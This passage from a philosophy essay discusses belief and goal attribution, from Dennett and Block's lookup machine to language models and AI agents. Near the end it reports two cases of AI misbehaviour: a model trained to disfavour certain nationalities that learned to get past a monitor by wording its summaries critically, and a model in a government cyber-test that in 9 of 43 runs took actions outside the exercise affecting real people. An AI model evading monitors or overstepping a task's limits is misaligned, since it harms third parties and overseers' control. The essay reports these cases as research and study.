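- It always thinks that it is getting a fly, and is sometimes wrong.
- It thinks that it is getting a fly when it gets a fly, and bark when it gets bark.
- It always thinks that it is getting either a fly or a piece of bark.
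- It always thinks that it is getting something small and dark.

Only the first attributes a mistake to the animal. Bennett and Dennett agree that an interpreter must sometimes be able to attribute mistakes. If a creature could be neither wrong nor ignorant, saying that it believes something would add nothing to saying that the thing is true.

Dennett thought evolution could justify the first description. If natural selection favoured the snapping because it usually caught flies, then the animal is after flies. Bennett replied that an observer can often choose without knowing anything about evolution, by looking at what else the animal does. If it catches flies in several other ways and ignores every other chance to eat bark, it probably wants flies and has mistaken the bark for a fly. If it never meets flies or bark in any other situation, there may be no good way to choose, but Bennett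 doesn't think this matters as long as observers can identify mistakes elsewhere.

He applies the same method to a monkey that gives a warning cry. It might want the other monkeys to believe there is a leopard nearby, or only want them to climb a tree. The first description is better if the monkey's cries tend to make the others do whatever would be sensible with a leopard nearby, which is not always climbing a tree.

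Bennett's method should eliminate many apparent ties between interpretations of people too, because people do many different things. But it can't guarantee that one interpretation will be best overall, since two interpretations of Ella might each fit some of her behaviour better than the other.

### When two interpretations give different reasons

Suppose Brown and Jones both predict that Ella will leave a party early, and she does. Brown says she left because she believed her friends were tired of her. Jones says she believed that they enjoyed her company, but that she had to get up early. If the two accounts of her beliefs describe equally real patterns, it is unclear what would make either explanation true.

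An experiment could often help decide between rival explanations of an action. Someone could tell Ella that her morning appointment had been cancelled, or her friends could beg her to stay. Jones would expect the cancellation to keep her there, while Brown would expect the pleading to. As in the umbrella test, an observer removes one reason and sees what happens. Rival explanations usually lead to different predictions, so experiments should be able to break most ties.

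Suppose that over many parties Brown and Jones are right equally often. Their explanations conflict, because Brown thinks Ella believes that her friends are tired of her, and Jones thinks she believes the opposite. So we can't simply say that both are true, as we could if Ella had both a worry about her friends and an early appointment, since two different properties can both be causally relevant to one effect.

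Byrne suggests that if the facts leave open which of two interpretations is right, an interpretivist should say that the person "indeterminately" believes the disputed proposition. The claim that Ella left because she believed her friends were tired of her would then be neither clearly true nor clearly false. Both men could still truly say that she left because she thought it was time to go.

An inner event determined which of the woman's two beliefs explained her taking the umbrella, but such an event might not settle the disagreement between Brown and Jones. Suppose Ella got up to leave just after a friend yawned and looked at the clock. Brown would say she noticed that her friend was bored, and Jones that she noticed how late it was. A brain scan might show exactly which signals led her to stand, but what she noticed depends on the wider pattern of her behaviour, and Brown and Jones disagree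 about that pattern.

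## Whether behaviour is enough for belief

Brown and Jones disagree about what Ella believes, but neither doubts that she believes something. On Dennett's account, anything that behaves as she does should also believe something, however it works inside. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine that seems to be a counterexample.

### A machine that looks up its answers

The machine holds typed conversations of up to an hour. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To decide what is sensible, they might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. When the questioner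 responds, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one, and types its fourth, and so on.

A smaller version stores the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply to each remark the questioner might make at each point. If the questioner had only ten possible remarks at every turn, a five-turn conversation would require 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,110 stored replies. Both versions only match what the questioner has typed against the table.

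A table for real English would be impossibly large. Suppose the questioner types 100 words, each of which could be any of 10,000. The number of possible inputs is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table with one reply per atom could only cover inputs of up to 20 words. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but the table must include replies to them because Aunt Bertha would reply to gibberish too. Block suggested saving space by limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. That would raise the limit to 27 words.

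Block's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The machine can answer anything as sensibly as a thinking person can.
2. The machine doesn't think.
3. So the ability to answer sensibly isn't enough for thinking.

Block extends the argument from typing to behaviour in general. A robot's eyes might work like a camera that takes pictures made of black and white dots. The robot could then receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time, and programmers could store a movement for each. It could see rain through the window and pick up an umbrella. It would also have a stored response for every situation that could have arisen but didn't, so what it would have done in those situations doesn't distinguish it from a person. He was writing about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason, but something that can't think presumably has no beliefs either.

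In support of the second premise, Block points out that if the machine makes a pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own brilliance. Block would count Martians as intelligent even if their psychology were very different from ours. He excludes only processing as elementary as the table's, and would exclude it even if the table had come into existence by a cosmic accident.

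### Manthra and paralysis

Brian McLaughlin and John O'Leary-Hawthorne discussed the reverse case, a being called Manthra. Dennett, replying to them in *Get Real*, describes Manthra as having normal inner processes but no control over outward behaviour. If Manthra has beliefs, behaviour isn't necessary for belief, just as the table suggests it isn't sufficient.

The nearest real case is paralysis. Dennett accepts that people can still have a mental life if the paralysis affects only their control of their bodies. But he says that real patients have years of ordinary behaviour behind them, and he expects their mental lives would soon fade without more such behaviour. He gives no evidence for this, and says that how long it would take is an empirical question.

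A better reply for someone who ties belief to behaviour is to count what patients would do if their muscles worked. The same reply covers Manthra if all that is missing is a connection to the muscles. But some repairs would give Manthra a new ability rather than restore the use of an existing one, and nobody could tell which repairs these are without knowing what goes on inside Manthra.

The table is a harder case for Dennett because its actual and possible behaviour already match a believer's.

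### Cow-sharks, magnets and prepared jokes

Dennett's first reply is that such cases are only logically possible. If a cow gave birth to something that matched a shark atom for atom, a biologist would treat the question of whether it was a shark as a joke. Dennett thinks such cases matter only to people who want to know what belief would be in every logically possible world, and he doesn't think belief has an essence of that kind.

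Block had already answered that logical possibility is enough, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Whether this answer also works against Dennett depends on what Dennett is claiming. Dennett's statement that being reliably predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to being a believer sounds like a claim about what belief is, and the table counts against that claim. If he means only that everything in our world that behaves like a believer is one, then a machine too big to fit in the universe is not a counterexample.

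Dennett's comparison with magnets fits the more modest claim. People first classified things as magnets because they attracted iron. Physicists later found that the atoms in a magnet line up in a particular way. Dennett asks what physicists would call something that attracted iron without this alignment, or had the alignment but didn't attract iron. He thinks they would have more important things to worry about, since their theory depends on the two going together. Likewise, everyday psychology starts from regularities in behaviour, and scientists then look for whatever in the head accounts for them. Dennett admits that if people had found the same "belief-boxes" in human heads and in redwood trees, where they did nothing, explaining the boxes would have come first.

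An electromagnet is something like the first case. It is a coil of copper wire that attracts iron when a current runs through it, although the copper has no alignment like a bar magnet's. Physicists call it a magnet because of what it does, but someone who knows how it works can also predict that it will stop attracting iron when the current stops.

Dennett agrees with Fodor that a brain full of sawdust couldn't sustain beliefs, because a believer needs parts that can change as its beliefs change. He says that meeting a plausible believer without such parts would refute his whole theory. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, points out that on views like Dennett's, a lump of plain balsa wood that always acted like a person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous would have that belief. Dennett could accept this and still be sure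 that no such wood exists. But Dennett's requirement doesn't exclude Block's machine, which has at least one part that changes, the record of how far along the tree the conversation has gone.

Dennett's most interesting reply is that preparing for hard problems in advance is an intelligent thing to do. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake working out witty answers to things people might say, and had memorised them, the jokes would still be his. Sailors similarly find their position by looking up results that someone calculated on land. So finding a lookup table inside a machine doesn't prove that no intelligence was involved, because somebody had to understand the possible questions to write good answers.

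Block agrees that intelligence produced the answers, but attributes it to the programmers. Dennett concedes that someone who looked inside might be unsure whose intelligence it was. Wilde's case is easier because he wrote the jokes he tells and understands the remarks he is answering.

The robot's apparent beliefs are harder to credit to its programmers than its jokes are. When the robot sees rain and picks up an umbrella, the people who wrote its table may have been dead for years. They worked out what it should do if it rained, but none of them believed that it was raining today, so if anyone has that belief, it is the robot.

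### One pattern, two ways of producing it

Suppose the programmers had modelled the table on the woman with the umbrella, so that it responds exactly as she would in every situation. Any description that shortens the record of her behaviour would shorten the record of the table's behaviour by the same amount, so by Dennett's compression test both show the same pattern. Either the table has the same beliefs as the woman, or having beliefs depends on how the pattern is produced as well as on whether it is there.

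Parts of Dennett's *Get Real* favour the first answer. He imagines that Tweedledum recognises faces by checking a list of features, while Tweedledee takes in the whole face at once. If they did equally well under all conditions, Dennett would call the difference physiological, too fine to count as psychology. The table and the woman would also do equally well under all conditions. Dennett says it's no big deal where we draw the line between physiology and psychology, but in Block's case, whether something has a mind at all depends on it.

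Schwitzgebel gives a practical reason for ignoring inner workings. People care what their friends believe because they care how those friends will act, feel and reason. Suppose Trina and Jordan are alike in all these ways but have very different brains. If only Trina's state counted as a "belief", people would want another word for what the two have in common, and that word would be more useful. This is a good argument for counting Jordan as a believer, but it doesn't extend to the table, because Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience among the things people care about. He thinks something with no experiences could be a borderline believer at best.

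The second answer has more to recommend it, since the table and the woman differ in a way that the idea of compression itself brings out. The table is like a bit map, because it stores each response separately. The woman's brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and has no room for such a list, so it must produce her responses in some far more compact way. If she learns that a shop has closed down, a fairly small change in her brain will affect what she says and does in countless situations. An engineer who altered the table's reply to "Is the shop open?" would change that one reply and leave all the others as they were. Telling the table that the shop has closed does lead to suitable replies from then on, but only because the programmers wrote out a whole branch for that case. A description of the woman would generate the entire table, so the pattern is there, but the machine makes no use of it.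 (The voting process that turned blurry stripes into bars was at least a short procedure.)

Dennett had already moved towards this answer in 1978, when he responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference. He proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion, in which each further step multiplies the resources needed. Each extra word of input makes the table about 10,000 times larger, but a person can listen to one more word with the same brain.

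Block replied that this concedes his view, because it sets a condition on how a machine works. He also thought the condition was ad hoc and unclear. If a machine only has to postpone the explosion until the test is over, a cut-down table might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since their brains may only postpone it too. Block also doubted that the condition was enough. A computer that calculated the path of every particle in a person's body could go on doing so without any explosion, but he thought it would only be imitating the person's thinking. He admitted that he hadn't fully argued for this, and he gave little reason to reject the view that such a simulation would think.

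If beliefs are patterns that make behaviour easier to describe, it is reasonable to require that a believer's internal workings be much simpler than a list of everything it might do, so calling this requirement ad hoc seems too harsh. But Block is right that anyone who accepts it can no longer hold that behaviour alone determines whether something has beliefs.

### What the second answer costs

On the second answer, being a believer requires more than being predictable from the intentional stance. An observer who attributes a belief to a stranger also assumes something about what is inside the stranger's head. This assumption is still much safer than Fodor's, because it doesn't require sentences in the brain.

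Requiring particular inner states for belief may be too strict. The philosopher Robert Williams excludes Block's machine by requiring a distinct inner state for each belief. In *Book Symposium*, Pautz (2021) discusses this view and asks us to imagine an early human whose brain has such states. Every hour the brain switches to a network without them, or back again, while the person's experiences and behaviour stay the same. It is implausible that this person would repeatedly lose all their beliefs and regain them an hour later without noticing.

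Pautz instead excludes the machine because it isn't conscious. Accepting this reason would replace the question of how the machine works with the question of whether it has experiences. It would also be a larger concession for Dennett than limiting the size of the table.

A less demanding option, which Byrne allows for in his account of interpretivism, is to let behaviour decide unless something inside overrides it. If someone turned out to be a hollow shell controlled from Mars, people might stop attributing beliefs to him, however convincing his behaviour was. Byrne takes the example from Christopher Peacocke, who imagined a computer on Mars that controls a human body using a vast list of what a typical person would do in each situation. Peacocke held that the body has no beliefs. Byrne finds this debatable, and thinks it shouldn't make any difference if the computer were small enough to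 fit inside the skull. If Byrne is right about the computer's location and Peacocke is right about the body, then the computer's reliance on a list overrides the behaviour, and its distance from the body is irrelevant.

### What a look inside could add

Internal evidence is useful even to someone who thinks that only behaviour matters, because observers see only a small sample of what a system would do, and internal evidence can help predict the rest. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Anyone who had read the program would have known that it couldn't keep up the imitation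 once a conversation depended on more than key words.

If it also matters how behaviour is produced, internal evidence can help decide whether a system has beliefs even when its behaviour isn't in doubt. An investigator could change one thing inside the system and see whether only a single reply changes or many related responses do, as the woman's would if she learned that the shop had closed.

A machine that fits in a room and can talk sensibly about anything for an hour is too small to be working from a complete table of replies. Dennett goes further and says that, in our world, only an intelligent, thinking agent will ever pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. But Block suggested a hybrid that wouldn't need a complete table. It would combine a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks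 like Weizenbaum's, and it would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. It is uncertain how long such a machine could keep up a conversation. A machine might also look up its answers on some subjects and work them out on others. An investigator who knew which subjects it handled in each way could have good reason to say that it has beliefs about only some of the things it discusses.

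## Attributing beliefs to language models

A language model is a network of artificial neurons that takes in a text and gives a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. A program picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the reply is complete. The network can't be working from a complete table of replies like Block's. One small version of Llama 3 has 8 billion adjustable numbers and learned from 15 trillion pieces of text, far more than it could store. jacktlab makes this point in *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, which applies Dennett's two black boxes to language models.

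People take the intentional stance towards language models all the time. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a programmer who decides that Google's model Gemini is confused because it thinks he is using one software tool when he is using another. He corrects this in his next message, and the advice usually improves. But "Gemini" could refer to at least three things:

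- the trained network, which is the same for every user
- one conversation, meaning the network together with the text so far
- the character the model is playing, which is a helpful assistant unless someone asks for a different one

Philosophers, including Beckmann and Butlin (2026) in *Where is the Mind?*, have begun to debate which of these has the beliefs. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, excludes a fourth candidate, the computer itself. On List's view, agency belongs to the whole system the computer runs, just as choices are made by a person rather than by the person's brain considered as an organ.

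Whether an observer attributes a belief to a conversation or to the network affects which predictions succeed. Suppose a user mentions that she is allergic to nuts. An observer who attributes this belief to the conversation will correctly predict that the next recipe contains no almonds, but one who attributes it to the network will wrongly expect the same caution in a stranger's conversation. By contrast, an observer who attributes to the network the belief that Paris is the capital of France can predict replies to millions of people without attributing it to each conversation separately.

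### One question in three settings

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Aristotle thought that heavy things fall faster than light ones, in proportion to their weight. Someone wants to know whether a model believes that a 10-kilogram iron ball and a 1-kilogram one, dropped together from a tower, land at almost the same time (as they do). She tries 20 wordings in each of three settings:

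- She asks directly. The model gives the right answer 19 times.
- She asks the model to play Aristotle and then puts the question to him. It replies 18 times that the heavy ball lands first.
- She asks for a program that predicts how long each ball takes to fall 20 metres, and checks the program against measurements. The right answer is about two seconds for both, whereas on Aristotle's rule the light ball would take ten times as long as the heavy one. The program is right 19 times.

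"It believes that the balls land together" predicts 19 + 2 + 19 = 40 of the 60 replies. "It continues in character" predicts 19 + 18 + 19 = 56, but the observer has to know beforehand what the assistant, Aristotle and a competent programmer would each answer. The code that Dennett's frames of dots called for can put a price on this:

| Description | Answers needed beforehand | Replies predicted | Bits for answers and exceptions |
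|---|---|---|---|
| List every reply | none | none | 60 |
| It believes that the balls land together | 1 | 40 | 56 |
| It continues in character | 3 | 56 | 24 |

For a single question, the character description is much better. But if she asks 100 questions in all three settings, and Aristotle would disagree with modern science on 30 of them, the character description needs 300 answers. Many of these are repeats, because the assistant and the programmer always agree, and Aristotle agrees with them on 70 questions. We can predict the same replies from 130 answers by attributing 100 beliefs to the model and listing the 30 it departs from when it plays Aristotle. The 100 beliefs belong to the network, which stays the same across roles, and the 30 departures belong to the character.

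This simpler description treats the role as a performance by a model that knows the correct physics. She could test that by asking the model for the program while it is still playing Aristotle. If the program gives two seconds for both balls, the role affects only what the model says about falling objects. If it gives Aristotle's times, the character's opinion also guides what the model does.

### How deep a role goes

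Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, ran experiments of roughly this kind, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. They had it play 15 historical figures, including Charles Darwin. A written instruction was enough to make it identify itself as the character every time. For each figure, they collected claims that the person would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that light waves travel through an invisible "aether".

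They then wrote one of these claims into a conversation as if the model had just made it, and replied that many experts disagreed. After training on 300 answers in character, the model stood by only 14% of the false claims, compared with 65% of the true claims that the character would have accepted. It often withdrew a false claim while still talking like the character, so it hadn't simply dropped the role. When a later question depended on a false claim, the model reasoned from that claim about a third of the time.

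A more thorough kind of training, which used a written account of the character's outlook and his reflections on himself, gave a different result. The model now stood by 62% of the false claims and reasoned from them 70% of the time.

Sturgeon and colleagues also used a probe, a simple classifier that learns to use the network's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, the lighter training raised the scores of the character's false claims by only 0.05, and the thorough training raised them by 0.12. The probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. Still, the probe and the conversations both suggest that the lighter training changed what the model said much more than what it would rely on. It makes sense to describe the lightly trained model as accepting modern science and playing a part. After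 the thorough training, that description does not fit more than half of the replies to the challenge.

A change of context can also give a model a new belief without making it role-play. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, and stopped only when given convincing evidence or prompts designed to break its instructions. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues think the plain instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself.

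They contrast this with MASK, a set of prompts that other researchers use to measure honesty. One prompt casts the model as a secret-service agent who has to tell the president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini's reply described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a short story might. In scenarios like this, telling Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always brought back its usual identity. When they asked Gemini who was likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A false statement to the president therefore doesn't show that Gemini was trying to deceive anyone, because the lie belongs to the character and not to the network playing it.

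### Why models are harder to read than animals

Smith and colleagues needed an account of belief to work out how researchers could test a lie detector for AI. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, so a test needs examples in which researchers already know what the model believes. Like Dennett, they hold that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief.

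Observers usually know what an animal wants, which helps them infer its beliefs from its behaviour. This is harder with a language model. Its apparent beliefs depend on context far more than an animal's do, and when given a description of a situation, it may simply play along. Nobody is sure what a model wants, if it wants anything, so an observer may have to infer both its beliefs and its desires from the same few replies.

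A chatbot also does little except talk. If a man says that a safe is empty but comes back at night to open it, his action shows that he doesn't believe what he said. A chatbot that contradicts itself has only made two statements, and neither is better evidence of what it really believes. Smith and colleagues suggest that models which use software tools may be easier to interpret, because their actions can contradict what they say. The program in the illustration serves the same purpose.

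### Agents that keep records

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, use systems of this more active kind to make the positive case. A language agent combines a language model with files that record its observations, plans and goals. In one experiment, a group of these agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their suggestions in its plans. An observer who did not attribute that goal to the agent would see a long list of conversations with little to connect them.

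Language agents are easy to interpret as acting on beliefs and desires. According to interpretivism, a system that is this easy to interpret in that way has beliefs and desires, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have them.

The bearer of the beliefs here is the network together with the agent's files. All the residents can run on one network and still have different beliefs, because each has its own files. The plans for the party would probably survive if engineers kept the files and replaced the network with a newer one, but would be lost if they deleted the files. Fodor's picture of belief fits these agents surprisingly well, since Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify an agent's belief with a sentence in its memory. But that can't be true of everything an agent believes, because it acts as if parties need guests, and its files may contain no sentence to that effect.

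List reaches a similar conclusion about agency but treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, not as its definition. If people can explain a system well only by treating it as an agent, that is a reason to think it is one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. Unlike Dennett's definition, this allows that the stance could work on something that isn't an agent, as it would on Block's table.

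One objection to attributing beliefs to language models is that they give different answers to different people. List replies, following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that accurate beliefs would help a system predict text, so training might well produce them. Whether models have stable beliefs is therefore an empirical question.

### Useful descriptions and real patterns

It can be useful to describe a model as believing something even if it has no real pattern of belief. The programmer who said that Gemini thought he was using a different tool fixed his problem, and it didn't matter to him whether Gemini would make the same assumption tomorrow. A real pattern of belief has to be stable enough that the same attribution predicts what the system does, allowing for some noise, when the wording, the task and the stakes change.

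How stable a belief must be depends on what holds it. The belief that a user is allergic to nuts has to last for only one conversation, but a belief held by the network should appear in nearly all conversations, except where a role or new information explains the difference.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured this kind of stability in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked a model 16 questions, some about how likely something was and others that called for a decision or offered a bet. They then tried to summarise the model's opinion about each case as a single number *z* between 0 and 1. They estimated *z* from some of the answers and tried to predict the others from it.

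A single number with enough decimal places could encode any set of 16 answers, so Smolin and Wilder had to limit how *z* could be read. For yes-or-no decisions, they required the following relation:

log(P(yes) / P(no)) = α + β × log(*z* / (1 − *z*)), with β greater than 0

Each question has its own α and β, which are the same for all cases in an area. A higher *z* must always make "yes" more likely. Like Millhouse's penalty for interpretation, the restriction stops the observer from building the answers into the rule for reading them.

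For the most capable models, these predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second number did not detectably improve them. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For the most capable models, asking only how likely something was gave over 90% of the predictive success of using all the other answers.

A bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking if the chance of winning is above one in three. A model that puts the chance at 60% but refuses the bet is incoherent, because it is not acting on the probability it stated. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described only by the penalties for mistakes. The strongest model required nearly the same probability in both cases.

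This is good evidence that capable models have real patterns of belief about some matters, which is a much stronger claim than that the word "belief" is convenient. But the questions were all about yes-or-no facts, and none required the model to play a role, such as Aristotle. The results therefore support the claim that beliefs are stable across tasks and wordings more than the claim that they are stable across roles.

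Smolin and Wilder also compared how much of the pattern in a model's answers comes from the network and how much from the single conversation. They had two models reason about a case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, but usually less well than answers that followed the same piece. The network therefore accounts for part of the pattern, and an observer who has read the conversation can predict more.

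### When fluent text misleads

In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that the intentional stance has done harm. People instinctively assume that anything they can talk to has beliefs, feelings and even consciousness. Language models encourage this assumption by producing phrases such as "I feel" and "I understand", which are common in their training text. Worden calls the assumption false because nothing happens inside the computer except digital electronics.

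In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare the tendency to see a mind in a language model to seeing faces in clouds, and call it "linguistic pareidolia". Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist, had the same effect on people in the 1960s with far simpler methods. Freire and colleagues say that the impression of a mind can be much stronger than the evidence for one, but they do not say that every such attribution is wrong.

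The point about electronics proves too much, because it would apply equally to brains. Worden's argument about conversation is better. When one person tells another "he will come", they both know who "he" is because they share a set of facts they take for granted, which linguists call common ground. Worden thinks language models have no stable common ground and can switch from one set of facts to another partway through a reply, which would explain why they make things up.

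If that were true without exception, attributing beliefs even within a single conversation would soon fail. Smolin and Wilder's results are evidence against such a strong claim for the best models, though their questions didn't test long conversations, where accuracy can decline, as Freire and colleagues note. The warning about feelings is better supported. Someone who successfully predicts a chatbot's answers and bets based on what it seems to believe has no more reason to think it is sad when it says so.

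### What to ask for besides prediction

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether a model has internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is strong. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could then read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered that activity to change the colour of a square, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

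Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about action inconclusive, and think that instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. They suggest two replies. Each session may create a separate agent, so that the agent playing chess today has no interest in the poetry yesterday's agent wrote. Or a model may have some constant aim, such as pleasing the user, and its inconsistent answers may be lies.

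Both replies could make beliefs too easy to attribute. An observer who keeps dividing a model into more agents will eventually have a new one for every answer, and will predict nothing. Similarly, an observer who explains each answer that doesn't fit the attributed belief as a lie has to be able to predict when the model will lie.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to build a "thought logger" that would record what a system believes, wants and supposes from moment to moment, using its internal computations and, where necessary, its surroundings. Chalmers accepts that someone who knew the algorithm could in principle predict everything a model does without mentioning beliefs. But that person wouldn't know why the model did it, and would miss what many different cases have in common. The logger would also have to do more than detect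 which concepts are active, since "kill humans" and "don't kill humans" involve the same concepts.

Researchers can already change something like a belief in a language model. In a 2022 experiment that Chalmers describes, they altered a middle layer of an early model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also began to advise people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. The edit therefore affected answers that nobody had edited, as a change in belief should. But it seems to work in only one direction. Chalmers, drawing on work by other researchers, notes that the prompt "Rome has a tower called" doesn't lead the model to continue with "the Eiffel Tower".

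## Attributing goals to AI agents

An AI agent that works on a task for hours gives an observer much more behavior to interpret than a chatbot does. It chooses an approach, runs into obstacles, and gives up or tries something else. People readily explain this by saying that it wants to finish the task. To test that explanation, an observer has to check whether it predicts the agent's choices better than an explanation that mentions no goal.

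### A goal or a habit

The obvious alternative to attributing a goal is attributing a habit. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It might be trying to fool its owner, or it might just have learned that whining gets the door opened. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it is probably acting from habit.

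The same doubt arises about a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. This language could be part of a plan to get past the monitor or just a reflex, and the summaries alone aren't enough to tell which.

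Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, formalised the comparison. A system can be described as a device, meaning a rule that gives an output for each input, or as an agent, meaning something that tries to maximise a particular quantity. They used Bayes' rule to calculate, from a system's behaviour alone, the probability that it is an agent, and tested the method on objects moving around a simple grid.

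For a single choice, the two descriptions can give the same prediction. A mouse that wants cheese and a device that turns towards the smell of cheese will go the same way. But if someone adds walls to the grid and moves them between trials, we can still predict from the goal that the mouse will find a way round, whereas a device that only lists responses needs new entries for each layout, much as Block's machine needed a stored reply for every conversation.

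### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's idea that attributing a goal is justified to the extent that it helps predict behaviour. Its measure compares predictions that assume the goal with predictions that assume every available move is equally likely.

An agent can have a goal and still be bad at achieving it, so the measure needs a setting for competence, written β. For a single choice among *n* moves, it assumes that

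P(move) = exp(β × payoff of that move) / (the sum of exp(β × payoff) over all *n* moves)

If β is 0, the agent moves at random. As β increases, it picks the best move more and more reliably. The score is then

score = average of [log P(move) − log(1/*n*)]

with β set to whatever value makes the score highest. For a series of moves, the method adds up the scores for each move, and a move's payoff includes what it makes possible later.

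MacDermott and colleagues work this out for a mouse in the middle of a small grid. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Let the payoff be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best setting is β = log 2, because exp(log 2) = 2 and exp(−log 2) = 0.5, which gives the right move a probability of 2/2.5 = 0.8. Using natural logarithms,

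score = 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves.

The score measures the evidence for the goal. Suppose an observer initially thinks the mouse is equally likely to be an 80% cheese-seeker or to be moving at random. Each move towards the cheese multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each move away by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After eight moves towards the cheese and two away, the odds are 1.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 6.9 to 1. After 100 moves in the same proportion, they are more than 200 million to 1.

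However, a mouse can do better than random movement without pursuing the cheese. Suppose a mouse always turns right, wherever the cheese is. If the cheese is on each side equally often, this mouse scores 0, as it should. But if the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, the mouse scores 0.37, nearly twice as much as the clumsy mouse that is pursuing the cheese. An experimenter can expose the habit by putting the cheese on the left more often.

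A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the formula allows β to be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is no accident either, but they note that one could make the score negative in such cases.

### Goals that fit too well

MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row and a goal in the top right corner. Wind sometimes blew the agent towards the cliff. When they made more of the agent's moves random, its score fell towards 0, as one would expect.

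They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. Agents that played perfectly now scored lower for the goal they had been given. Many other ways of moving would also have reached it, so success was weak evidence that the agents were pursuing it. But the score stayed high when the researchers searched for whichever goal best predicted an agent's moves. That goal was narrower than the one the agent had been given, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if it were pursuing those squares in particular.

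The score also depends on what the observer allows the goal to be about. An agent that always responds to a given situation in the same way gets the maximum score for the goal of making exactly the moves it makes. Measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it produces would therefore be pointless. This is a more technical version of the problem with attributing to the lectern a desire to stay where it is. A useful goal has to concern something beyond the agent's own actions, such as where the mouse ends up.

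Even then, the score may not distinguish an end from a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions can affect its final goal only through an intermediate result, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the final goal. If a man can get a boat only by earning money, his behaviour at work will look at least as much like the pursuit of money as the pursuit of a boat.

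Calculating the score requires trying out different ways of behaving in the agent's environment, which may be impractical in environments much bigger than a toy grid. With a large AI agent, investigators can use a cruder test. They can change one thing, rerun the agent, and see whether the goal or belief they attributed to it still predicts what it does.

### An attack on a real software project

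In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested how well AI models could attack computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that its model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks. In 9 of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

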